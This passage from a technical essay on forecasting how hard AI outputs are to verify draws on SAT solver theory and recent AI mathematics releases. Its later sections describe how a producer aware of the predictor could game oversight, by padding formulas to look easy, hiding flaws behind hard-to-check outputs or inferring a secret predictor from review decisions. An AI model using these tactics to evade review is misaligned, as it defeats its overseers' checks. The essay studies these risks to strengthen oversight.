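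Together, the withdrawals and revisions affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4 per cent. The share with problems is at least that high, because the count includes only problems that someone had found. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs without a Lean version.

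Reviewers could not decide whether other manuscripts were correct. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that a mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The article's author also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, about the release, and its reply described at least one prominent result as "a serious hallucination". Without an expert audit or a Lean proof, nobody can tell whether the model found an error or rejected a correct proof.

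A formal proof does not rule out every wrong verdict. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and supplied a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks that the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs. A reader who accepted the paper because Lean had accepted a proof would still have been mistaken about what the computer had checked. The same mistake can happen when a SAT formula does not encode the intended question.

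Lean also does not check whether a result is new. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presented in August, included a Lean certificate for each result. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how OpenAI staff announced in 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, when it had found solutions already in the literature.

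OpenAI handled three further claims in late October more cautiously. One is a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which says that no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT instance in less than exponential time. The proof and a Lean version are public, and three specialists will examine them, including two who helped to formulate the hypothesis, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI is withholding a 1,147-page proof about the equations of particle physics until a committee of physicists is convinced it is correct. РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* reports that the proof of the third claim, about how waves concentrate, was finished on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day.

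The time taken to check a result is a running time, and a hardness model could learn from it. For the Navier–Stokes problem, Mint gives 88 hours for finding the solution and 17 hours for formalizing and verifying it. A useful training set would need the checking time for every result, including failed attempts. A missing Lean version could mean that an attempt failed after a week or that nobody made one, and only a failed attempt is evidence that a proof is hard to check.

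The release could also supply some of the missing labels for wrong verdicts. If mathematicians recorded their opinions of the unformalized manuscripts now, later Lean proofs or discovered errors would show which opinions had been right. The labels would be incomplete, since the proofs hardest to formalize would get them last.

### Counterparts to SAT features

The studies above and experience with SAT suggest four measurements that a hardness model for AI outputs might use. These are inferences, and nobody has tested them together.

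The length of an AI output corresponds to the number of variables and clauses in a SAT formula. Longer outputs take longer to read, and the number of changed lines helped to predict review effort in both pull request studies. However, Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that length and polish no longer separate good papers from bad ones, because AI can produce both with almost no effort. Length may therefore predict reading time but be a poor predictor of the chance of a wrong verdict.

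The number of dependent steps corresponds to the graph statistics that describe how clauses connect. A proof with 40 separate cases can be as long as one with 40 steps that each rely on the one before, but in the second proof an early mistake undermines every later step. The same effect occurred between papers in October, when one sign error led to three withdrawals. A program could measure the longest chain of steps and count how many later steps rely on each one, if the output states what each step uses.

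Running several quick checks on an output is similar to probing a problem briefly with several solvers. An overseer could ask five small models for a verdict and treat a three-to-two split as a sign that the output is hard to check. Agreement is weaker evidence that it is easy, because the models may miss the same errors. Three checks that each miss an error 30 per cent of the time will all miss it 2.7 per cent of the time if their misses are independent, but 30 per cent of the time if they always miss the same errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a comparison of human and AI reviews of scientific papers, found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for two human reviewers.

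A reviewer's early progress could help predict the total checking time, just as a solver's first few thousand dead ends can help predict its run time. If a reviewer confirms 10 of 40 steps in 15 minutes, the whole proof should take about an hour. This estimate will be too low if the reviewer began with the easy steps. Picking steps at random avoids that bias, much as random probes do when estimating the size of a search tree, but a small sample can still miss a single step that takes a week to check.

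### A triage example

Even a fairly accurate predictor produces mostly false alarms when few outputs are hard to check. Suppose an overseer receives 1,000 outputs, 2 per cent of which are hard to check, and a predictor catches 80 per cent of those but also flags 10 per cent of the others. The predictor would flag 16 outputs that are hard to check and 98 that are not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
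|---|---|---|---|
| Resist checking | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Ordinary | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

The predictor flags 114 outputs, or 11.4 per cent of the total, but only 16 of those actually resist checking. Rejecting every flagged output would be a mistake, since six in seven are ordinary. The flags are still useful for deciding where to look harder, because a random selection of 114 outputs would contain only two or three that resist checking.

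If an in-depth check takes five hours and a routine one takes half an hour, checking everything in depth takes 5,000 hours. Checking only the flagged outputs in depth and the rest routinely takes 1,013 hours, 570 for the in-depth checks and 443 for the routine ones. However, four resistant outputs then get only a routine check.

The share of correct flags depends heavily on the assumed rates. If 20 per cent of outputs resisted checking, about 67 per cent of the same predictor's flags would be correct. If the share of resistant outputs stayed at the original 2 per cent but the false alarm rate were 1 per cent, about 62 per cent would be correct. Reducing false alarms therefore matters more here than catching the last few resistant outputs.

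The missing label makes these rates hard to measure. By checking the flagged outputs in depth, an overseer would learn that 14 per cent of the flags are right, but not that the predictor catches 80 per cent of the resistant outputs, because the ones it misses are among the 886 that were not flagged. If a missed output makes the check time out, the overseer learns about it when the check reaches the cutoff. If the check instead returns a wrong verdict, someone has to re-check unflagged outputs in depth to find the miss. Re-checking a random sample of 200 would take 1,000 hours, and there is a 36 per cent chance that the sample would contain none of the four missed outputs.

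## What theory says about predicting hardness

SAT is NP-complete, but a SAT solver's running time can still be easy to predict. A solver that always tries all 2ⁿ assignments to a formula's n variables, even after it has found a solution, is very slow, but anyone can forecast its running time exactly by counting the variables. At a billion assignments per second, it needs about 18 minutes for 40 variables and 13 days for 50.

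An overseer can also find out whether a deterministic solver finishes within an hour by running it for an hour. A forecast is therefore useful only if it takes less computation than running the solver to the cutoff.

No quick method can correctly predict whether every program will finish within a given time. Suppose a predictor needs one minute to forecast whether any given program will finish within an hour. A programmer could make the forecast wrong by writing a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code, then stops at once if the forecast is "over an hour" and idles for two hours if it is "under an hour". But an overseer needs forecasts for one particular solver, and this argument does not rule those out because the solver does not contain the predictor.

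### Formulas without short proofs

Resolution has a single rule, which derives the clause C ∨ D from the clauses C ∨ x and D ∨ ¬x. The rule is sound because D must hold if x is true and C must hold if x is false. A resolution refutation is a list of clauses ending with the empty clause, in which each clause comes from the formula or follows from two earlier ones by this rule. Its length is the number of clauses. According to *A Dichotomy Theorem for the Resolution Complexity of Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, virtually every complete solver in practical use relies on resolution, so the length of the shortest refutation sets a lower limit on the solver's running time.

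Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that this limit can be very high. His formulas encode the false claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with at most one pigeon in each. Each pairing of a pigeon with a hole has a variable that is true if the pigeon is in that hole. One clause per pigeon requires it to be in some hole, and one clause for each hole and each pair of pigeons forbids the pair from sharing that hole. Ten holes give 110 variables and 561 clauses. A person sees at once that the pigeons don't fit, but the length of the shortest refutation grows faster than any polynomial in the formula's length. Nordström and de Rezende (2023), in *Lecture 20*, give an exponential form of the result, in which a refutation needs at least 2^(δn) steps for some constant δ > 0 and every large enough n.

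A proof by Pavel Pudlák uses a courtroom game. The defendant claims that the pigeons fit in the holes. The prosecutor asks questions such as "Is pigeon 3 in hole 7?", notes the answers and wins once the notes contain an explicit contradiction. The prosecutor may also erase notes, and follows an instruction book with one page for every set of notes that can arise. Any refutation can be turned into such a book. The prosecutor starts at the empty clause and asks about the variable that the last step removed. The answer makes one of the two parent clauses false, so the prosecutor moves to that clause and erases the notes on variables outside it. Each clause accounts for at most two pages, so a short refutation would give a book with few pages.

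The defendant can force the book to be thick by secretly placing n/4 randomly chosen pigeons in random holes before the trial. For any other pigeon, the defendant answers "no" until the notes rule out half the holes, then secretly picks a free one. To win, the prosecutor must at some point have notes on n/4 pigeons at once that, for each pigeon, either give its hole or rule out at least half the holes. Such notes conflict with all but a tiny fraction of the random placements, so the book needs exponentially many such pages to cover every placement.

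Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random formulas have the same property. At any fixed ratio of clauses to variables, the shortest resolution refutation of a random 3-SAT formula, if one exists, is almost surely exponentially long in the number of variables. Neither theorem depends on an unproved assumption, and both would hold even if the recently claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis is correct, because they limit only resolution, not algorithms in general.

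These theorems show that solvers are slow on certain formulas, but slow runs can still be predictable. A program that recognizes a pigeonhole formula with many holes can predict that any ordinary clause-learning solver will time out. The theorems do not give a time in seconds, because the bound 2^(δn) depends so heavily on the constant δ. With 100 holes, the bound is about a thousand steps if δ is 0.1 and about 10³⁰ if δ is 1. A forecaster would still have to time the solver on small formulas and extrapolate.

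A different proof system can also remove the difficulty. Haken notes that extended resolution, which can introduce new variables as abbreviations, refutes the pigeonhole formulas in polynomial length. The DRAT format also allows new variables, so a short certificate can exist for a formula that an ordinary solver will not finish in any practical time.

### Telling short proofs from long ones

A solver may also be slow on a formula with a short refutation, because it still has to find that refutation. *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (Atserias and Müller, 2019) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always tell whether a formula has a short refutation.

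They give a polynomial-time translation of any 3-SAT formula F into another formula G, of size r. If F is satisfiable, G has a refutation of fewer than r^a steps. If F is unsatisfiable, G has no refutation of 2^(r^b) steps or fewer. Here a can be arbitrarily close to 1, and b arbitrarily close to ½. At those values, a G of size 10,000 would have either a refutation of about 10,000 steps or none shorter than 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) steps. Anyone who could quickly tell these cases apart could quickly decide whether F is satisfiable, and so quickly solve every problem in NP.

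Roughly, G encodes the statement "F has a resolution refutation of a certain length". If F is satisfiable, this statement is false and easy to refute. Given an assignment that satisfies F, one can show line by line that every clause in the supposed refutation contains a true literal, but the last line is the empty clause, which has no literals. If F is unsatisfiable, refuting G would mean proving that F has no refutation of that length, and such lower bounds are hard to prove. Atserias and Müller could not establish this for the most natural version of G, despite considerable effort, and had to use a harder version.

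The theorem also implies that, unless P = NP, no solver can always find a refutation in time polynomial in the size of the formula and the length of its shortest refutation. A solver may therefore be slow even when a short refutation exists, so an overseer who knew that one existed could not conclude that the check would be quick.

The theorem rules out a fast test for short resolution proofs that is correct on every formula, but a fast test could still be correct on most of the formulas in an overseer's queue. The formulas that Atserias and Müller construct are statements about proofs of other formulas, and the theorem does not show how often similar formulas occur among circuit comparisons.

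An empirical hardness model also has a different task, which is to forecast one solver's running time on one distribution of instances. Finding out whether that solver finishes within a polynomial number of steps is not NP-hard, since one can run it for that long. The practical question is whether one second of measurement can replace an hour's run. That saving matters a great deal to an overseer, but it is a constant factor of 3,600, which theorems separating polynomial from exponential time do not address.

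### What a sample of instances guarantees

Learning theory does offer guarantees for a single distribution. Gupta and Roughgarden (2015), in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, assume an unknown distribution of instances, a set of algorithms, and a cost between 0 and H for each algorithm on each instance, such as running time with a cutoff of H. A learner draws m instances independently from the distribution, runs every algorithm on them and picks the one with the lowest average cost. Suppose that

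m ≥ c(H/ε)²(d + ln(1/p)),

where c is a constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − p, every algorithm's average on the sample is within ε of its true average. The learner's choice therefore costs at most 2ε more, on average, than the best algorithm in the set.

The number d is the set's pseudo-dimension, which measures how varied the algorithms are. It is the largest number of instances that can each be given a time limit so that every combination of meeting and exceeding the limits occurs for some algorithm. Three instances have eight such combinations and each solver produces only one, so the pseudo-dimension of SATzilla's seven solvers is at most 2.

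For a finite portfolio, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient sample size. With seven solvers and a cutoff of 1,200 seconds, about 1,130 instances are enough to estimate every solver's average running time to within 60 seconds with 95 per cent probability. Estimating the averages to within 6 seconds takes a hundred times as many instances. Adding solvers increases the sample size much less. A portfolio of 700 solvers would need only about 2,050 instances for the 60-second accuracy.

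Similar bounds apply to runtime predictors. A linear model with d features has a pseudo-dimension of at most d, so the number of training instances needed to find a nearly optimal one grows roughly in proportion to d. Regression trees have comparable bounds that depend mainly on the number of nodes.

But the best model in a family may still be poor. Gupta and Roughgarden take the features as given, and if an easy instance and a practically unsolvable one have identical features, a model will predict the same running time for both, however much data it is trained on. The bound also requires a cap H on running time, because without a cutoff the averages of heavy-tailed running times may never converge.

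The hardest assumption for an overseer to satisfy is that the training instances and all future ones are independent draws from the same distribution. The guarantee no longer applies if the producer changes after training or chooses its outputs in response to earlier checks.

Gupta and Roughgarden also consider instances that arrive in an arbitrary sequence. The learner picks an algorithm before each instance and aims for low regret, which is the gap between its average performance and that of the best single algorithm in hindsight. They show that no method can guarantee low regret for some natural families of algorithms with a continuously adjustable setting, because a tiny change in the setting can completely change how the algorithm performs. They also show that low regret can be achieved when some randomness in the instances prevents a worst-case sequence.

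Low regret also would not protect an overseer against instances that no solver in the portfolio can solve in time, because regret is zero if every solver times out on every instance.

### Generating a solver's failures

If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time program for SAT gives wrong answers on some formulas. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case*, show how to find such formulas. Let B be a deterministic program that answers "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" within n^k steps on formulas of length n. The paper's procedure takes B's code, k and n as input and outputs at most three formulas. For infinitely many n, B is wrong about at least one of them.

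The procedure first builds a program S that uses B to search for solutions. When B returns "satisfiable" for a formula, S sets the first variable to true and to false, runs B on both resulting formulas and continues with one for which B returns "satisfiable". If B returns "unsatisfiable" for both, at least one of its three answers is wrong, because a satisfiable formula must remain satisfiable for at least one value of the variable. S checks any full assignment it reaches, so it never reports an incorrect solution.

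The procedure next builds a formula φ that encodes the statement "there is a satisfiable formula x of length n for which S finds no solution". It can do this because S runs in polynomial time and the procedure has its code. The statement is true for infinitely many n, since otherwise S would solve SAT efficiently. The procedure then runs S on φ. If B gives inconsistent answers during the search, the procedure outputs the formulas involved. For these n, if B answers "unsatisfiable" for φ, B is wrong about φ. If S finds a solution to φ, that solution contains x, and the procedure runs S on x. S cannot solve x, so B must either give inconsistent answers or wrongly answer "unsatisfiable" for x.

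A version for randomized programs assumes that NP differs from RP, the class of problems that such programs can solve in polynomial time without ever wrongly answering "yes". It finds the formulas with probability at least 1 − 1/n. Choosing randomly among them gives a source on which B is often wrong. Vereshchagin's *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* raises B's error rate on such a source to nearly one in three.

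The theorem concerns wrong answers, and a complete solver never gives one, but its timeouts can be turned into errors. Suppose B runs a deterministic solver for n^k steps and answers "unsatisfiable" if the solver hasn't finished. B is wrong only on satisfiable formulas that the solver cannot finish in time, so the procedure must output one of these. If that formula were a verification query, its satisfying assignment would describe a flaw that the solver cannot find before the cutoff. If B instead answers "satisfiable" after a timeout, the procedure must output an unsatisfiable formula that the solver cannot refute in time.

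The procedure is very slow as a practical attack. Its running time is n^(d·k²), for some constant d. Even if d were 1, generating formulas of length 1,000 against a solver allowed 10⁹ steps (k = 3) could take up to 10²⁷ steps. The result guarantees failures only at infinitely many lengths, which could be far apart, and does not identify which of the three formulas the solver fails on. It also does not show that a runtime predictor can be made to predict wrongly, because a predictor might correctly forecast a timeout on every hard formula the procedure produces.

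Gutfreund and colleagues also construct one fixed source of formulas on which every polynomial-time program makes errors, again assuming that NP differs from RP. The source picks a program at random from a short, slowly growing list, runs it and outputs the result as a formula. For any solver, the list eventually includes a program that generates formulas on which that solver fails. The source takes slightly more than polynomial time to run.

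### Worlds where hard instances are costly to find

*A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes five possible worlds, and no proof has ruled out any of them as ours. They differ in how hard NP problems are and in who can produce the hard instances.

| World | NP problems | Making hard instances |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Easy in every case | Impossible |
| Heuristica | Hard in the worst case, easy on average | Possible, but itself intractable |
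| Pessiland | Hard on average | Easy, but not together with their solutions |
| Minicrypt | Hard on average, and one-way functions exist | Easy, together with their solutions |
| Cryptomania | As in Minicrypt, with public-key cryptography | Easy, together with their solutions |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, because nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer. A producer could choose two primes and submit a multiplication circuit with the query "Does this circuit ever output this product?" The producer would know the answer is yes, but the overseer's solver would have to factor the number to find out.

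In Heuristica, the producer would find it much more difficult to make the checks hard. Impagliazzo illustrates this with a teacher, Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss in front of the class. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss cannot solve in a day, and a year to find one that Gauss cannot solve in a month. An overseer in Heuristica could limit how hard the checks get by limiting the computing time the producer spends making them hard.

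Repeated rounds weaken this protection, because the time needed to solve a problem may depend on the time spent inventing it. Suppose that each solution leads to the next problem, and that solving each problem takes twice as long as all the work that led to it. If the first problem takes an hour to invent, it takes two hours to solve. The second problem then follows three hours of work and takes six hours to solve, and the tenth takes more than 39,000 hours to solve.

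Impagliazzo's other example is close to circuit verification. In Heuristica, a program could check most circuits quickly, but an engineer may want the smallest possible circuit for a task. Smallest circuits are rare and apparently take exponential time to find, so they may be the ones on which the program fails. Similarly, checks that are easy on ordinary designs might be hard on outputs that an AI system has heavily optimized.

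Gutfreund and colleagues add a sixth world, Super-Heuristica, in which a single program does well on every distribution that anyone can sample efficiently. Their theorem shows that this world cannot exist, because a program that succeeded on all such distributions would make NP problems easy in every case. Heuristica remains possible because each distribution there may need its own program. In Heuristica, an overseer whose solver fails on a new kind of output could in principle build another that handles it, but would have to keep building new ones as the outputs changed.

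None of the five worlds captures how solvers perform in practice. The blog post *Rethinking Heuristica* (Computational Complexity, 2024) points out that people can now solve many NP problems that arise in real work, while cryptography remains secure. Secure cryptography requires problems that are hard on average, which rules out Heuristica. SAT researchers told the blogger that the hard problems are the ones designed to be hard, but the blogger does not know how to express this mathematically. A reader replied that solvers often fail in practice and that people tend not to publish the failures. If so, the published record makes practical instances look easier than they are.

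## How a producer that knows the predictor could game it

Researchers have already used running-time predictors to make test problems harder for solvers. A producer that benefits from slow checks could use the same methods.

The earliest experiments used the Combinatorial Auction Test Suite (CATS), a program that generates artificial auctions modelled on real markets. Some researchers had found that their algorithms ran much faster on CATS auctions than on certain older artificial ones. In *From CATS to SAT*, Leyton-Brown recalls wondering whether realistic auctions are easier or whether his team had chosen the wrong settings. To find out, the team varied the generator's settings at random, trained a model to predict running times, and used the predictions to decide which auctions to keep.

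### Weighting instances by predicted hardness

The method generates many instances and keeps each with probability proportional to its predicted running time. The table shows the effect on a generator whose instances take 1, 10 or 100 seconds, assuming exact predictions.

| Time (s) | Original share | Share × time | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
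| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.36 |

Weighting raises the average from 2.8 seconds, the sum of the third column, to 39 seconds. In general, it changes the average from E[T] to E[T²]/E[T], where T is the running time. It therefore raises the average most when running times vary widely, and has no effect if every instance takes equally long.

The predictions do not need to be very accurate. If the model predicted only 10 seconds for the 100-second instances, the new average would still be 10.5 seconds, almost four times the original.

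Rare hard instances make the method wasteful. In the example, someone who always keeps a 100-second instance and keeps the others in proportion must generate about 36 instances to keep one. Leyton-Brown and colleagues reduced this waste by training a second, cruder model that used only the generator's settings. They chose settings for which this model predicted hard instances, then divided each instance's weight by the crude prediction so that the crude model's errors would not bias the final mixture.

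This raised the average hardness of the generated auctions by up to a factor of 100, and many were much harder than anything the team had seen with the default settings. The actual times were still short, though. Two of the auction types, modelled on the sale of airport slots and on job scheduling, had originally taken less than a second to solve, and their hardest new instances took about 10 and 31 seconds. The method also only selects from what a generator can already produce, so it cannot find other kinds of hard instance.

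### Evolved and learned instances

An evolutionary search can find hard instances without a predictor. It runs the solver on a set of instances, makes small random changes to the slowest ones and repeats. Van Hemert (2006) did this for constraint satisfaction, SAT and the travelling salesperson problem, and found instances harder than those in popular benchmarks. Each step requires solver runs, so the search slows down as the instances get harder. A producer with a copy of the overseer's predictor could use its forecasts instead, which take far less time, but it might then find instances that the solver finishes quickly despite a long forecast.

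A similar search can look for instances with chosen feature values. In instance space analysis, researchers plot instances by their features on a two-dimensional map, which shows where each solver does well and which regions contain no test instances. Smith-Miles and Bowly (2015) filled empty regions for graph colouring by evolving new instances towards chosen points on the map. They wanted more varied tests, but their results also show that someone can deliberately adjust an instance's features.

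A producer can also create hard instances without any search by multiplying two primes and asking for the factors. *Hard instance generation for SAT* describes efficient translations of such factoring problems into formulas designed to be smaller and harder.

Learned generators try to imitate formulas from real applications. For years their formulas resembled the originals but were far too easy to solve. *HardSATGEN* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested several of these generators on formulas that compare industrial multiplier circuits. The solver CaDiCaL took between 14 and 307 seconds on the original formulas, but 0.28 to 0.63 seconds on those from GCN2S, one of the learned generators.

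Li and colleagues' own generator avoids this by preserving the original formula's core, the clauses that make the formula unsatisfiable. It renames the core's variables, reorders its clauses and builds new clauses around it. For the eight multiplier formulas, CaDiCaL's average times on the new versions were within 17 per cent of its times on the originals.

Random new clauses can create a much smaller core. For example, the clauses (a ∨ b), (¬a ∨ b) and (a ∨ ¬b) are satisfiable, but adding (¬a ∨ ¬b) makes them unsatisfiable. A solver could then refute the whole formula from these four clauses alone. The generator can fix this by adding a new variable to one of them, such as changing the first to (a ∨ b ∨ c), which makes the four satisfiable again. It then has to look for the next small core, usually by solving the formula and examining the proof.

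*HardCore Generation* (2024) replaces that slow step with a graph neural network that predicts which clauses belong to the core. The table compares this generator, HardCore, with HardSATGEN and two fast generators that don't account for cores. The test formulas came from a company's circuit comparisons.

| Generator | Average solving time, as a share of the original (%) | Time to generate one formula (s) |
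|---|---|---|
| W2SAT | about 0 | 1.2 |
| G2MILP | about 0 | 3.3 |
| HardSATGEN | 267 | 6,441 |
| HardCore | 176 | 4.3 |

At these speeds, a thousand formulas take about 75 days with HardSATGEN and 72 minutes with HardCore, so a producer could make hard unsatisfiable formulas in large numbers. But both generators start from hard formulas and copy their cores, so they do not create new kinds of hardness. HardCore works only for unsatisfiable formulas, and in a verification query an unsatisfiable formula means that the design has no flaw. A producer could therefore use HardCore to slow an overseer down with sound designs, but not to hide a flaw.

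### Looking easy without being easy

A producer could also make an output look easy to the predictor without making it easier to check. For example, a random 3-SAT formula with 400 variables and 1,704 clauses has the critical ratio of 4.26 clauses per variable. The producer could add 200 new variables and 200 clauses that contain only new variables, none of them negated. Setting every new variable to true satisfies all the new clauses, so the longer formula has a solution exactly when the original does, and the solver's work is practically unchanged. But the ratio falls to 1,904/600, or 3.17, well below the hard region, so a model that relied on the ratio would forecast a short run.

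Simplifying the formula before measuring it undoes the trick. A variable that appears with only one sign can safely be set to the value that makes every occurrence true, and doing this for the new variables deletes all 200 added clauses. If the new variables appeared with both signs, the measuring program could split the formula into parts that share no variables and measure each part separately. The standard feature program for SAT already runs a preprocessor first.

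However, padding that shares variables with the original formula is harder for a simplifier to recognize. Deciding whether one clause follows from the others is coNP-complete, so no fast simplifier can remove every redundant clause unless P = NP.

Padding would have much less effect on features that come from running a solver. A third of the variables in the padded formula are irrelevant, so a tree-search probe may have to set up to 50 per cent more variables before it reaches a contradiction. The extra depth makes the formula look harder, or no different if the program divides the depth by the number of variables. A short local search that left 10 clauses false in the original might also leave 10 false in the padded version, which would lower the share of false clauses only from 0.59 to 0.53 per cent.

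An overseer could use this disagreement as a warning and look more closely at any formula that seems easy from its clause counts but hard from the probes.

The experiments with learned generators also indicate which features are easy to fake. Modularity, a common graph statistic, measures how cleanly a graph divides into densely connected groups. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which it correlated strongly with the running time of clause-learning solvers. Yet GCN2S matched the modularity of the multiplier formulas to within 4 per cent on two of the four graphs measured, and its formulas were still trivial to solve. *HardCore Generation* found little evidence that such statistics indicate how hard a generated formula is. A statistic can thus correlate with difficulty among formulas from ordinary work but stop doing so once someone produces formulas to match it.

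These generators made easy formulas that resembled hard ones, but a producer trying to avoid scrutiny would need hard formulas that look easy. That also looks feasible for graph statistics, since Li and colleagues can raise or lower modularity with a single setting while keeping the hard core intact. They were trying to imitate formulas, not to fool a predictor, so it remains a conjecture that such an attack would work against a full set of features.

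Probing features are harder to fake because the formula has to behave like an easy one while a solver works on it. But a probe lasts only a few seconds, so a formula could pass if the solver reaches its easy part first. A longer probe reduces this risk but uses up more of the computing time that the prediction could save.

A producer might also prevent a forecast altogether by submitting a formula so large that the predictor can't compute its features in the time allowed. SATzilla's 60-second limit on computing features was sensible when nobody was trying to exploit it, but an overseer who sets such a limit should treat a missing forecast as a forecast of "hard".

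### Classifiers that people try to game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this kind of contest mathematically. In its example, a school might want to select students by the number of books in their household, which correlates strongly with a child's success at school. Parents who know this can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

The model is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each input. Contestant has an input x and may change it to y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant's payoff is f(y) − c(x, y). Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so Contestant changes a rejected input if it can gain acceptance at a cost below 2. Jury wants the decision to be right for the original input x.

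Suppose each book costs 0.02 on this scale and the school wants to accept households that originally had more than 150 books. If it sets the threshold just above 150, any household with more than about 50 books can afford to reach it. If it sets the threshold at 250, a household with x books has to pay 0.02 × (250 − x), which is less than 2 only when x is above 150. The school then accepts exactly the households it wanted, but those with 151 to 249 books have to buy more, and any that don't will be rejected.

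The same approach works whenever costs are separable, meaning that each input has a value and changing it to another input costs the difference if the new value is higher, and nothing otherwise. Because changes between inputs of equal value are free, Jury gains nothing by distinguishing between them and only needs to find the right threshold on the value. The algorithm tries a limited number of thresholds on a sample of labelled examples and picks the one with the fewest errors. Hardt and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, its accuracy comes as close as desired to the best possible.

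With general costs, even closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no polynomial-time method can always find a locally optimal classifier, meaning one that no small change would improve, unless P equals PLS. PLS is the class of problems that ask for a local optimum of this kind.

Hardt and colleagues also tested the model on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a standard classifier, even when the spammers did only a little gaming and their costs were known only roughly.

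An overseer could apply the same reasoning to runtime forecasts. Suppose outputs with a forecast below 60 seconds get a light review, and a producer can easily lower any forecast by a factor of ten. Moving the limit to 6 seconds would restore the intended division, but honest producers with forecasts between 6 and 60 seconds would then face closer reviews. If a producer can lower a feature almost without limit and without effort, as with the clause ratio before simplification, no threshold helps and the overseer should drop the feature.

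The analogy fits padding better than deliberate hardness. Padding a formula does not make it easier, just as buying unread books does not make a child a better student. But if a producer changes how hard an output is, the correct forecast changes too. Sometimes the overseer wants this. If a producer writes simpler code to lower its forecasts, the predictor has improved the outputs.

Keeping the predictor secret can slow a producer down, but Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not robust, since details may leak and outsiders can often learn a classifier from its decisions. A producer that submits thousands of outputs and sees which ones get a close review can use the results to train its own copy of the predictor.

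### Forecasts that change the outputs

A predictor can lose accuracy even if nobody tries to game it, because people react to forecasts. In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for models whose use changes the data they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a distribution shift caused by deploying the model, and argues that adversarial attacks can be seen as one case. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives traffic forecasts as an example, since drivers who avoid a road because of a predicted jam may prevent the jam.

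Suppose an overseer publishes p, the share of outputs it expects to time out, and the producer responds by simplifying its work, so that the actual share is 0.3 − 0.5p. If the overseer forecasts 30 per cent, 15 per cent time out. If it then retrains and forecasts 15 per cent, the producer simplifies less and 22.5 per cent time out. The next two rounds give 18.75 and 20.6 per cent, and the share settles at 20 per cent, where the forecast matches the result.

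A stronger reaction can prevent retraining from settling down. If a forecast of p makes the actual share 0.5 − 1.5p, or zero when that is negative, forecast and result still agree at 20 per cent. But an overseer who starts at 30 per cent and keeps retraining gets results of 5, 42.5, 0, 50, 0 and 50 per cent, then keeps alternating between 0 and 50. Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that repeated retraining settles down if the data react weakly enough to the model, under certain conditions on how the model's errors are measured.

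Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate forecasts are always achievable in a certain statistical sense, however strongly they influence events, but shows that such forecasts are often undesirable. For example, an overseer might give lighter reviews to outputs forecast to time out, and the producer might then make every output time out. The forecasts would all be correct, but no output would be properly checked.

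### How the incentive depends on the overseer's response

A producer's gain from influencing a forecast depends on how the overseer responds when the forecast is "hard". The table lists the incentives for a producer whose only goal is to have its outputs accepted.

| Response to a "hard" forecast | Incentive if the output is sound | Incentive if the output is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Reject it or send it back | Simplify the output, or make it look easy | Make it look easy |
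| Review it more closely | Simplify or make it look easy, to avoid delay | Make it look easy, to avoid scrutiny |
| Review it more lightly | Make it hard or make it look hard, to save time | Make it hard or make it look hard, to hide the flaw |

Lighter review is the most dangerous policy, because it rewards a producer for defeating the check. Few overseers would choose it openly, but they may adopt it in practice. If a reviewer with a long queue approves whatever is still unresolved at the end of the day, a producer benefits from outputs that nobody can resolve. An overseer who accepts a design because a solver ran for a day and found no flaw creates the same incentive.

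If outputs predicted to be hard to check get closer review, the producer has no reason to make checks harder, but it can gain by making a flawed output look easy to check. Even a few flawed outputs that pass as easy can do damage, because they go to the reviewers who spend the least time on them.

Rejection also encourages simplicity, and a producer can usually respond honestly by rewriting the output. But rejection also excludes outputs that are complicated for good reasons, such as highly optimized circuits.

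An AI system could do this without intending to. If its developers train it on whether reviewers accept its outputs, the training favours whatever gets accepted, including features that happen to lower a forecast. The experiments described so far show that people can generate hard instances and copy features that are quick to compute. It is still a conjecture that AI producers will learn to exploit a runtime predictor.

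### Retraining and audits

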